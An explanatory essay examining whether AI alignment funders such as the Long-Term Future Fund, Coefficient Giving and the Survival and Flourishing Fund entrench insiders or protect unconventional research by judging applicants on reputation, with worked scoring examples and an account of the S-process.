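# Does funding alignment researchers on their reputation entrench insiders or shelter unconventional work?

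## How alignment researchers are funded on their reputation

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of this research, and several of them decide mainly by judging how applicants reason, what they have written and who vouches for them. Does this entrench insiders, or does it shelter unconventional work that would otherwise go unfunded?

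Reputation-based funding means deciding a grant mainly on an evaluator's view of the applicant, based on past writing, past work, references and acquaintance. An evaluator is anyone who judges applications, such as a fund manager or programme officer. Project review means deciding a grant mainly on a written plan, which reviewers score against stated criteria. Both definitions include "mainly" because hardly any funder ignores either the plan or the person. An insider is an applicant whom an evaluator, or someone the evaluator trusts, already knows in person or through work.

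### Why evaluators look at the person

Alignment has no agreed test of progress. Much of the research concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so a result can be correct even if nobody can show that it improved safety. This difficulty shaped the work of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, in later years mostly from AI. Its managers did not routinely forecast what a grant would achieve. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained in a public question-and-answer session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020) that five disagreeable people need a long time to settle on a measure that makes sense to all of them. A useful set of forecasts for his own project, the discussion site LessWrong, took him five to ten hours. Rough calculations of cost-effectiveness were also uncommon. In a discussion of the April 2023 grants, one manager guessed that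 colleagues did them explicitly for 5 to 20% of grants.

Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. One LTFF manager wrote in 2020 that anyone certain that very advanced AI would soon arrive as large neural networks would have little reason to fund speculative work on other routes. The manager was not certain of this, and so was willing to fund whatever "a sufficiently large subset of smart researchers" would find promising. This rule is neutral between research programmes, but somebody still has to judge which researchers are smart.

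The same disagreement makes "heterodox" ambiguous. A heterodox researcher holds assumptions that most of the relevant experts reject, but those experts may be machine-learning academics or the alignment community. Someone who proves theorems about idealised agents may look eccentric to the academics and ordinary to the alignment community, and the reverse may be true of a machine-learning professor who thinks AI will never seek power.

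The LTFF made 263 small grants in the year to March 2023, averaging $34,600. Habryka's explanation in 2020 for the small size was that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many donors disliked giving to individuals, which left a gap for people starting out. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the total for 2022 at about 250 grants worth $10 million, and a colleague estimated in the same discussion that one and a half full-time posts covered the work. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. At 2,000 hours per post, that allows roughly three and a half hours per application, even if staff did nothing else. Sending each plan to several outside reviewers would have taken much more time.

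Many of these grants had little project to review. They paid people from fields such as physics or mathematics to spend a few months finding out whether they were good at alignment research. Asya Bergal, an LTFF manager who later chaired the fund, thought this an excellent use of money because someone who turns out well may do useful research for a whole career. By that reasoning, the person's long-term potential matters much more than what they produce in the first few months.

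### One application at the Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who both worked on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), set out its procedure in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. Zhang also described a kind of applicant who often fell near the funding threshold. A recent graduate of an Ivy League or comparable university asks for a six- to twelve-month stipend. The graduate's mentor, a fairly prominent safety researcher, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not.

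The graduate would begin with an online form, which anyone could submit at any time. The managers wanted applications to be quick. In 2020 they suggested spending 30 to 60 minutes on an application for a well-developed project, then revised that to one to four hours. By then the Long-Term Future Fund had added an optional question about who had referred the applicant, to find out why applications had tripled since the previous round. Managers filtered out proposals unrelated to the long-term future (Habryka's example was a local charity that helps people recycle).

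One manager then becomes the application's principal investigator and weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost. The investigator might read the applicant's published work, talk to them and contact their references. For people with a doctorate in another technical field, Bergal considered their academic credentials, what their references said and whether their work was impressive by that field's standards. She put a lot of weight on whether the proposal made sense and on her own impression after a conversation. References could strongly influence a decision. In its December 2021 round, the Long-Term Future Fund granted Nicholas Whitaker $18,000 for blogging and movement building between two neighbouring intellectual communities, citing his "strong references" and how well placed he seemed to do the work.

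The investigator scores the application from −5 to +5, where zero means no impact and a negative score means harm. Other managers may read the notes and add their own scores. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair and described an imaginary working day in which the chair reads applications quickly, tries to form an independent view of each, and sets aside 40 minutes of a weekly meeting for controversial grants.

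The fund approves a grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, so a grant can pass even when a majority vote would reject it. Suppose five managers score an application, two at +5 and three at +1. The average is 2.6, enough to clear a threshold of 2.5, although three of the five would have turned it down. If one of those three expects harm and gives −2 instead, the average drops to 2.0 and the grant fails. Two enthusiastic managers can therefore get a grant approved when their colleagues are lukewarm, but will struggle if one colleague expects harm.

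The threshold changed with the money available. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh wrote. Zhang thought the median applicant like the graduate fell a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so the same person would have received a stipend in the autumn of 2022 and been rejected the following spring. The plan had already failed to impress, so the factors he said would shift his view all concern the person. More signs of dedication, a longer track record or exceptional talent would help. Evidence of deceit, a tendency to reckless unilateral action, or rumours not quite serious enough for a formal investigation would hurt.

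Approved applications go through a final check. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some LTFF managers also make grants, follows nearly the same steps. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, separate reviewers check these applications on matters such as charity law. Almost every approved application passes.

In the simplest form of project review, by contrast, the funder publishes criteria, applicants write plans to meet them, and several reviewers score each plan on each criterion. The funder then funds the plans in order of rank until the money runs out. Reviewers may also score the applicant's record, but only as one of the stated criteria. The graduate's application would probably fail early in this process, because only the mentor found the proposal compelling.

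The reverse case is a good plan from a stranger. Bergal said she has rejected applications for projects that would be good if someone executed them exceptionally well, because the applicant had no record in the area and no referee whom she trusted to be well calibrated. A panel that scored only the plans would have funded them.

But the LTFF also considered the project itself. Bergal said that, obvious misfits aside, she rejected most applications because she doubted the project would be valuable enough even if it went well, and a minority because she doubted the execution. Zhang and Parikh likewise wrote that applicant quality and the fit between applicant and project both weighed heavily. Roughly, the managers had to find the idea plausible, and their view of the applicant then decided many of the close calls.

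Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses a process much closer to project review, though without the outside panel. Hazell (2026) describes it in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years in its AI governance team. A grantmaker investigates a proposal and, if it looks worth funding, writes a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. The grantmaker can also ask for a different budget, tie the second half of the money to milestones or suggest an extra hire. Hazell still lists "people judgment" among the skills the job needs, meaning the ability to judge whether a particular team will carry out a plan that looks sound on paper.

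### The funders

The LTFF began in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project now housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism. By the time it closed, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each, according to EA Funds. Historically, about 40% of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 Bergal chaired the LTFF while also working there.

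The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that traces back to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and evaluations while donors decide where their money goes. In its S-process, evaluators rank grants separately and funders choose whose rankings to follow. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

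Hazell considers Coefficient Giving the largest AI safety funder by a wide margin. He also made a rough estimate, with low confidence and in twenty minutes, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than a billion in 2026. If he is even roughly right, a few dozen people's opinions of researchers strongly influence who gets funded. Not all of Coefficient's successful grants looked safe at the start. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students that grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), now one of the field's main training programmes.

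Manifund was a newcomer in 2023, when the LTFF listed it among the area's funders. It gives budgets to regrantors, people who make grants on their own judgement. Reputation affects both Manifund's choice of regrantors and the regrantors' choice of grantees.

The LTFF closed in August 2026. The main account is EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which Parikh, by then the fund's lead, wrote in his own voice. He gave several reasons for leaving. Other funders had moved into the area, he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable, and the grants that excited him most, often to individuals or for-profit companies, caused the most legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers develop a deep enough understanding to back promising but low-status ideas. The LTFF had relied instead on managers who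 spent most of their time doing the kind of work they hoped to fund. This presumably helped them judge technical work, and it also made them more likely to know the applicants.

Parikh explained that EA Funds did not give the name to a new team because the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and new managers would have started with a reputation they had not earned. About three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, stayed under the old managers' direction, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka that uses the S-process. The other quarter seeded a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

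A funder that worked by published criteria could change its staff and expect to make roughly similar grants. The decision shows that Parikh did not expect this of the LTFF. He, as donors had, treated the managers' judgement as what the fund had to offer.

### Two positions, and what "reputation" covers

Critics say reputation-based funding entrenches insiders, because evaluators trust people they already know or whose work they have read, and each grant improves the recipient's record for the next application. Defenders say it shelters unconventional research, because an evaluator who trusts a researcher can fund work that a panel would score poorly.

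People on both sides often run together three things that a good reputation can rest on: acquaintance, forum visibility and quality of reasoning.

Insiders are people the managers know, either directly or through someone else. Habryka said in 2020 that the managers had wide networks and could quickly gather good references on people without an established record. That helps newcomers whose supervisor or former colleague is in those networks, but not equally able newcomers whose referees are outside them.

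Evaluators know a forum-visible researcher through posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a site for technical alignment research) or the Effective Altruism Forum, and may never have met the researcher. This route is open to anyone with an internet connection, though it favors people who like writing for those audiences and have the time. Some evaluators have put real weight on it. In 2020, Habryka was asked how he would spend a hypothetical billion dollars. Among several guesses he admitted were random, he suggested scaling up LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and paying researchers who worked mainly there, with a system of peer evaluation to keep them accountable. He guessed this might use $100 million over ten years. He also ran LessWrong, so he was not a neutral judge of its value.

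Evaluators say they are looking for good reasoning, which is the hardest of the three to observe directly. Bergal's tests, whether a proposal shows understanding and how the applicant comes across in conversation, are meant to assess it without relying on fame or friends. But an evaluator with a few hours needs something to read or someone to ask, and the forums and the network readily supply both. So a list of grantees full of forum authors and friends of friends doesn't by itself prove favouritism. The evaluators may have looked for good reasoning everywhere and found it there, or they may have looked only on the forums and in their own networks.

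## The case that reputation-based funding entrenches insiders

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published seven posts about how the large AI safety funders choose whom to fund, after most of them had turned him down. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. In the first post he wrote that traditional donors would not pay for the center's work to continue, and that the center would have to close within 30 days. By the last post, in June, it had stopped operating.

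He charged that "AI safety funders are evaluating grants using an informal and subjective method." He was referring to Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wrote that none of them applies formal criteria to most governance applications. Without written criteria, nobody, including the evaluator, can be sure whether a grant serves the funder's aims or merely appeals to its staff.

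He also thought he knew why research proposals appealed to the staff. Using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, and giving part-credit for partial experience, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 people with political advocacy experience on the grantmaking teams. He argued that researchers understand research proposals and are often on friendly terms with the people who write them.

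Green-Lowe contrasted this with his previous job, running yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applications earned points, such as up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as the programme had pledged. Independent judges scored the criteria that could not be counted, and the organisers published the totals. A judge could still push up a favourite's score, but only by lying about whether the application met a written criterion. Green-Lowe would let funders overrule such scores if they explained why in writing.

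### What the funders answered

He sent all five funders advance copies of his last two posts. Several corrected factual errors, but he thought none answered his main point. The refusals he had received were brief. Open Philanthropy wrote that it doubted the Center's "political aptitudes" and that the Center did not clear its "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations of that legal type, whose donors get less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, including track record and strategic judgement, but weighs them "holistically". Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

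One LTFF manager told him that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. Another manager had once suggested comparing grants by how much each reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had since concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Habryka also gave the practical reason that very few competent people want to make grants full-time.

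Green-Lowe answered the problem of staff time by noting that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone, and that about half a percent of that would pay a couple of people to write scoring rules full-time. This is a fair point against a large funder, but for the LTFF, at its size in 2022, the same fraction would have come to only about $50,000.

The series has two limits as evidence about alignment research. First, Green-Lowe writes mostly about governance grants, where an evaluator can at least count meetings with congressional staff or amendments to bills. Second, one of his arguments weakens the case for his remedy. He argues that evaluators in AI governance cannot learn from results as malaria funders can, because the outcome that matters comes once and perhaps too late. That is even more true of alignment, and evaluators who don't know which past projects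 succeeded can't know which criteria deserve points.

The funders also already knew the Center. One LTFF manager had worked there until February 2024, a month before the fund rejected its application, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it more than once. A colleague of Green-Lowe's later blamed the closure partly on hasty hiring, staff in the wrong roles and the early departure of two founding members. Green-Lowe believed that funders had relied far too heavily on one colleague's loss of interest. If he was right, the application failed because of the Center's personal ties to the funders. His series is good evidence that applicants cannot check these decisions, but weaker evidence that the decisions favor insiders.

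### Associating with insiders

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who does not consider himself an effective altruist, was a Recommender (an evaluator) in a 2021 Survival and Flourishing Fund round that allocated $9.6 million. Afterwards he listed ten things that would get an organisation more money, and stressed that they were not the ten things he would prefer organisations to do. Some are innocent, such as applying at all and not being caught lying. Others are to fit an existing cause area, to avoid associations that make people uncomfortable, and to "associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest."

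Mowshowitz explained why association with insiders helps applicants. People who know insiders hear about the fund and learn what it looks for. Recommenders who know an applicant, or trust someone who does, can skip checks they have no time for. Familiarity also puts evaluators at ease, and he thought credible effective-altruist branding earned organisations the benefit of the doubt. Most of the money went to applicants with such branding in their titles, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement.

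His explanation runs together causes that need different remedies. Four mechanisms could each fill a fund's list of grantees with insiders:

- **Favouritism:** the evaluator applies a lower funding bar to acquaintances, out of friendship, loyalty or ease.
- **Better information:** the evaluator applies one bar to everybody but sees acquaintances more clearly.
- **Self-selection:** strangers do not apply.
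- **Conformity:** applicants adjust their views or plans to what evaluators like.

### Favouritism

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it", and that in such cases the risk of losing objectivity was much greater. This is a funder's account of its own grantmaking, but it is old and describes a risk without naming a grant that went wrong.

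Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, December 2025) describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, many of them friends, former colleagues or partners. Her sources generally thought people handled the resulting tensions in good faith. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so Ford had some reason to go easy on it, but she did not obviously do so.

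Very close ties can also cost an applicant money. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from the decision on Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, and believed it received a good deal less as a result. Favouritism is therefore more likely among looser ties, such as former colleagues or friends of friends, where no rule requires anyone to withdraw. Researchers have measured how much such ties affect scores on science panels, but the public evidence on AI safety funders consists mostly of recollections and refusal letters.

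### Better information

Insiders can also do better when the evaluator is impartial. Evaluators routinely ask about the person, and *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) gives typical questions, such as what the applicant's references look like and how strongly people who have worked with the applicant endorse them. An evaluator who already knows the applicant can answer these questions much better.

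The following numbers are illustrative and not estimated from real grants. Suppose applicants' true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, both among the evaluator's acquaintances and among strangers. The evaluator sees only an impression, which is true quality plus random noise with a variance of 25 for an acquaintance and 300 for a stranger.

A sensible evaluator does not take the impression at face value. The best estimate starts from the average and moves part of the way towards the impression:

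estimate = 50 + *w* × (impression − 50), where *w* = 100 / (100 + noise variance)

The weight *w* is 0.8 for an acquaintance and 0.25 for a stranger. An impression of 80 therefore gives an estimated quality of 74 for the acquaintance and 57.5 for the stranger. If the funding bar is 60, only the acquaintance gets the grant.

| | Acquaintance | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Impression needed to clear a bar of 60 | 62.5 | 90 |
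| Share who pass at a bar of 60 | 13% | 2% |
| Chance that someone of true quality 70 passes at a bar of 60 | 93% | 12% |
| Share who pass at a bar of 45 | 71% | 84% |

Acquaintances pass about six times as often as strangers, even though the two groups are equally good and the evaluator favours neither. If 100 acquaintances and 900 strangers apply, acquaintances make up a tenth of the applicants but receive almost two-fifths of the grants. Excellent strangers lose out as a result. A stranger of true quality 70 is among the best 2% or so of all applicants but still fails seven times out of eight.

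At a bar of 45 the order reverses. The evaluator assumes that an unknown applicant is about average, which now clears the bar, so a stranger fails only if the evaluator's impression of them is below 30. An acquaintance fails below about 44, because the evaluator's impression of somebody familiar is more reliable.

Funding bars are probably high in practice. The LTFF funded fewer than a third of its applications in the year to March 2023, which puts its bar above its average applicant. If the illustration is roughly right, each time the LTFF raised that bar, strangers' chances of funding would have fallen proportionally more than acquaintances' chances.

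Mowshowitz's round fits less well. He thought it had, if anything, too much money. An applicant mostly had to convince one Recommender that a grant was better than doing nothing, which sounds like a low bar. With a bar that low, if Recommenders had simply known more about insiders, that should have helped strangers, but he saw insiders getting the benefit of the doubt. Recommenders may have shown some favouritism. They also worried a lot about projects that might backfire, so they may have counted their own uncertainty against unfamiliar applicants.

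Favouritism, unlike better information, lowers the bar for acquaintances. Suppose the evaluator quietly adds 5 points to every acquaintance's estimate. The share of acquaintances who pass at a bar of 60 rises from 13% to 29%, and the weakest one funded now has an expected quality of 55. With better information alone, the weakest grantee in either group has an expected quality of 60. Comparing the average grantee in each group would mislead the evaluator into concluding that acquaintances are better candidates, because funded acquaintances average about 64.5 and funded strangers about 62 even without favouritism.

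A first grant makes later grants more likely. Suppose two applicants, both of true quality 70, are strangers to the evaluator, and one is lucky and gets a grant. The evaluator then reads her reports, talks to her and sees her work, so by the next round she is an acquaintance. If the evaluator judges the second applications afresh, the funded applicant has a 93% chance of another grant, while the other applicant still has a 12% chance of a first. Renewals can also take less work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in a forum discussion in May 2026 that the organisation makes some renewals very quickly, though it spends longer on others.

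In this version of the argument, the loop entrenches good researchers who were noticed early, at the expense of equally good ones who were not. It does not protect weak grantees. A stranger of average quality who is funded once by mistake has less than a 1% chance of being funded again as an acquaintance, because the evaluator can now judge them accurately.

One critic, writing in 2026 about unpaid AI governance practitioners in places such as Lagos, Nairobi and Jakarta, argued that funders mean to ask whether a person is doing valuable work but end up asking "can we verify this person through channels we already trust?" The critic proposed that funders judge the work itself, such as a drafted governance framework or a published essay, and send scouts to regions they do not know. Both proposals would make evaluations of strangers less noisy. In June 2026 Hazell, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker,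 thought the field was, if anything, lowering its standard for how rigorous an investigation must be. Less investigation adds little noise to an evaluator's view of a friend but a lot to their view of a stranger.

### Strangers who never apply

Mowshowitz put "apply at all" first on his list because he had seen that few suitable organisations applied. Applying took little effort and the sums were large. He warned that if outsiders do not know how the process works, insiders will do better by default.

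A stranger may also be right not to apply. At four hours per application, the top of the range the LTFF suggested in 2020, the 2% pass rate in the illustration means about 175 hours of work for each grant won. At a 13% pass rate, it is 30 hours. Strangers who work this out will stop applying, and the fund will then see few of them and may conclude that few are available.

Evaluators form their networks partly through hiring, which draws sharper complaints. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI team at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that tens of billions of dollars were held up because so few people could vet projects, and he asked readers to apply. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he no longer urges suitable friends to answer such appeals, because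 organisations plead for people and then turn thousands away. Muehlhauser answered that generalist posts often suit recent graduates and named four he had hired. Another commenter wrote that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. An anonymous commenter thought an honest advertisement would ask for 1,000 hours in AI safety, "preferably working with our friends".

These complaints are about jobs, and some come from disappointed candidates, but they bear on grants because the people hired bring their networks with them. Muehlhauser also offered evidence on the other side. His team recruits founders for organisations it thinks the field lacks, and he said much of its success had come from "people outside our immediate networks". But to free staff for this headhunting, Coefficient had closed an open request for proposals, though he would have preferred to do both. The closure removed a way for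 people the recruiters hadn't heard of to seek funding.

One reader of Transformer thought most of Ford's criticism was a few years out of date, because training organisations now actively recruit newcomers, and one of them, BlueDot Impact, advertises on LinkedIn. Another reader, who wanted a more balanced article, pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had courted traditional academics and had a £15 million grant programme that could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Such outreach increases the number of people unknown to funders who might apply, but it does less to help them once a private evaluator with a few hours to spare is assessing their applications. The institute is also a government body with its own procedures, so its example may not apply to private funders.

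### Writing for the evaluator

Applicants who know what evaluators like can tailor their proposals to it. Mowshowitz noticed that Recommenders readily accepted a plan with a standard story of impact. His example was a promise to write AI policy papers explaining that safe actions are good but unsafe ones are cheaper, perhaps with frequent mention of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought that most of the projects most worth doing were likely to fail, and that an organisation that tried a few of them and had nothing concrete to show would start to look suspect.

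Applicants also adjusted their budgets, because the S-process rewarded asking for more than they needed. Each Recommender entered the value of an organisation's first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and by default the software drew a straight line between them. If a group asked for $100,000, its last dollars looked nearly worthless, so it was hard to give it the full sum. If it could make a case for spending $1 million, the dollar at the $500,000 mark still counted for half as much as the first. The fund planned to let Recommenders draw other curves, which would weaken this incentive.

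Conformity of ideas is the more serious problem for research, and harder to prove. Ford collected criticisms of the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote drily in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But researchers may also crowd into a topic because it interests them, and funders may follow them. Ford reports no evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

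The illustration shows the incentive to echo an evaluator's opinions. Suppose an applicant can add 10 points to the evaluator's impression by doing so, without the evaluator noticing. At a bar of 60, this raises a stranger's chance of funding from 2% to 7% and an acquaintance's from 13% to 41%. The acquaintance gains more because the evaluator trusts the impression more. The acquaintance is also better placed to know which opinions to echo.

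Written criteria would not remove this. A grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders scored advocacy groups on how many meetings they held with Congress, the groups would book hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and that gaming a well-made five-page rubric is rarely worth the effort for a million-dollar grant. That seems right for meetings, but it is less clear what would stop applicants from tailoring a research agenda to a rubric that rewards, for example, a plausible path to safer AI, since the evaluator would still decide what is plausible.

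Insularity in this wider sense also keeps out people who never wanted a grant. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer in April 2026, included the claim that AI safety work had traditionally "excluded the public by design". That is mainly a complaint about political strategy, but the evaluators, the applicants and most of the referees come from the same narrow circle.

### Acquaintance as information

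The best reply to the critics is that an acquaintance's advantage may reflect real information, which a funder would be foolish to ignore. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Ford how much easier it was to take someone he already knew. He said of the stranger, "now I have to vet you". Evaluators who are short of time face the same choice when they allocate other people's money.

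The illustration supports this reply up to a point, because its evaluator makes the best possible use of each impression. To give strangers the same 13% pass rate, the evaluator would have to lower the bar for them from 60 to about 55.6, and so choose some worse bets over better ones. Private information can matter too, as the Center for AI Policy case shows. A forum commenter, who claimed no expertise on the group, said that when every major funder passes on an organisation there is typically a reason, and that funders have strong incentives not to publish it. An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it reflects such a reason or prejudice.

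The reply assumes, however, that evaluators know how accurate their impressions of people are. Suppose an evaluator treats impressions of friends as having a noise variance of 25 when it is really 100. The evaluator then funds 19% of friends, and the weakest of them has an expected quality of about 56, not the 60 the evaluator believes. This looks like favouritism, though nobody intends it. Reliable outcomes would correct the mistake, but alignment funders get few of them. Knowing someone for a long time probably does show whether they are honest, hard-working and easy to deal with. It is much less certain to show whether their unproven research idea is right, and evaluators and their friends are likely to share the same blind spots.

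Funders also partly choose how noisy their assessments of strangers are. A second independent assessment of each stranger, as rough as the first, would raise their pass rate at a bar of 60 from 2% to nearly 6%. Mowshowitz, who saw six- and seven-figure grants made on remarkably little evidence, recommended hiring assistants to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders started. That may not be worth the money for a fund making small grants, but skipping it is harder to justify for funders expecting to give away a billion dollars in a year.

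Finally, the reply justifies each decision separately, but a grant to a promising stranger also shows the funder how good that stranger is, which improves every later decision about them. An evaluator who compares each application with the bar, one round at a time, ignores the value of that knowledge and so makes too few such grants. The LTFF's short stipends for newcomers did provide some of this knowledge, but mostly about people who already had someone the managers trusted to vouch for them.

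## The case that it shelters unconventional researchers

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued for "hits-based giving", in which a funder tolerates several of the habits that critics of reputation-based funding complain about. The approach starts from expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their likelihood. By this measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder that avoided likely failures would miss most of the value. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which led to the huge rise in harvests called the Green Revolution.

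Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, which usually exists only for ideas that other funders have already backed. He wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise between many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In his ideal case, a trusted officer with deep knowledge of a field wants to support someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate, and the grant has few conditions or none. He also worried that staff would avoid grants that were hard to justify in public, so Open Philanthropy had other people write the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the idea.

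Karnofsky defended grants to friends in the same way. Open Philanthropy looked for officers with strong connections in their fields, and some were friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants. Karnofsky shared a house with people who had similar interests. If the best few projects produce most of the value, he argued, excluding friends' ideas could lose much of it. He wanted staff to disclose their ties to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without ties. Even then, he would make some grants that his friends strongly supported and outsiders did not.

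The risk of missing a great project is a good reason not to exclude friends, but it does not justify preferring them, because the loss is just as great when a stranger proposed the project. If great projects are as valuable as Karnofsky thought, a funder should also spend heavily on looking for them among strangers.

The funder's policy has since become more cautious. The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still does not require consensus, but it emphasises track records and calls for clear goals and "legible outputs". Staff do not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. The 2016 passage on friends is gone. A researcher who is still working out what the alignment problem is might have qualified under the older policy but not under this one.

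Parikh had a different reason for relying on the personal judgement of people who do the work themselves. In the closing notice from EA Funds, he doubted that full-time grantmakers could form convictions about overlooked or "low status" ideas. Habryka made a similar point in a 2026 conversation, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, where he told Chen, who works at Manifund, that grantmaking suffers when people do nothing else. Parikh and Habryka had both helped run a fund built on part-time managers, so they had reason to favour that model. A working researcher can form an independent view of an odd proposal, but may also dismiss a rival approach more confidently than a generalist would.

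### One champion against four colleagues

The way a fund chooses grants can decide whether an odd idea gets money. Suppose five evaluators score two plans out of ten. They give the conventional plan 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the odd one 10, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The averages are 6 and 4, so a fund that averages scores and has a bar of 5 will support only the conventional plan. If each evaluator instead has their own budget and spends it on their favourite, four pay for the conventional plan, and the one who gave the odd plan a 10 pays for that. That evaluator is a champion, someone who strongly favours a grant that colleagues rate poorly or do not understand.

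Whether separate budgets are an improvement depends on how often champions are right. Suppose the odd plan is worth 10 if the champion is right and 2.5, the mean of the other four scores, if the champion is wrong. If *p* is the chance that the champion is right, then:

expected value = 2.5 + 7.5 × *p*

Averaging the five scores gives 4, which is the expected value if the champion is right one time in five (*p* = 0.2). The odd plan exceeds the bar of 5 if *p* is above one-third, and beats the conventional plan if *p* is above about 0.47. So the defence needs evaluators who are right more than a third of the time when all their colleagues disagree with them. Parikh's argument gives some reason to expect this of people who do the work themselves, but he doesn't count how often it happens.

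The LTFF averaged its managers' scores and capped each at +5, which limited how much one enthusiastic manager could help a proposal. With five managers and the early threshold of 2.0, a proposal that one manager scored +5 could pass if the other four averaged 1.25. At the later threshold of 2.9, the other four had to average almost 2.4. Raising the threshold made funding depend more on agreement among managers, which is the opposite of what Karnofsky recommended.

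### How the S-process gives a champion money to spend

The S-process puts separate budgets into practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used it for years, and Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, adopted it in 2026 with some changes. A round on Lightcone Commons works as follows:

1. Applicants describe their work, the people involved and what they would do with the money. Evaluators can also recommend projects that did not apply.
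2. Each evaluator writes a funding order. It names the project that should get the first money, how much that project should get before another becomes equally worthwhile, and so on down the list. The list runs well past the sum the evaluator expects to direct, because nobody knows that sum yet.
3. Each funder writes a similar order for evaluators. A funder might send money through Alice until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's first, then through both. Funders can also choose projects directly.
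4. The software combines the orders. When several people want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would pay up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone.
5. Funders see which grants would result, and can then switch evaluators, give less or withdraw. After any change the other funders may respond, and the round ends when all of them approve.

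Suppose funders send $100,000 through each of the five evaluators in the example. The conventional plan needs $300,000 and the odd one needs $100,000. The four who prefer the conventional plan pay $75,000 each, and the fifth, who prefers the odd plan, pays for it alone. The four's low scores for the odd plan do not matter, because nobody in Lightcone Commons can block someone else's grant. This protects unpopular research, but it also removes the LTFF's check, under which one manager who expected harm could stop a grant.

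Habryka told Chen that it is important for the funder to move last. An evaluator may be tempted to rank a popular project low, expecting others to pay for it, and a funder who notices this can send the money elsewhere. Funders who distrust champions can also choose to follow the consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's version includes a "mean recommender", a virtual evaluator that averages everyone's valuations.

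Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round gives some evidence that the process funds projects a single judge would not. He thought that any one Recommender, given all the money, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of worthwhile projects. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found some projects worthwhile that others did not. But most of the money went to organisations with effective-altruist branding. Five evaluators with separate budgets will pick different projects, but the projects may be similar in kind if the evaluators share assumptions.

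The organisers' rules matter too. Habryka called the Survival and Flourishing Fund risk-averse in practice, citing as his main example its 2026 decision to stop speculation grants to advocacy organisations. Approved individuals make these grants quickly, and by default a grant also admits the applicant to the main round. He loosely estimated that the decision held up $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. He was about to launch a rival platform, so he had an interest in how the two compared.

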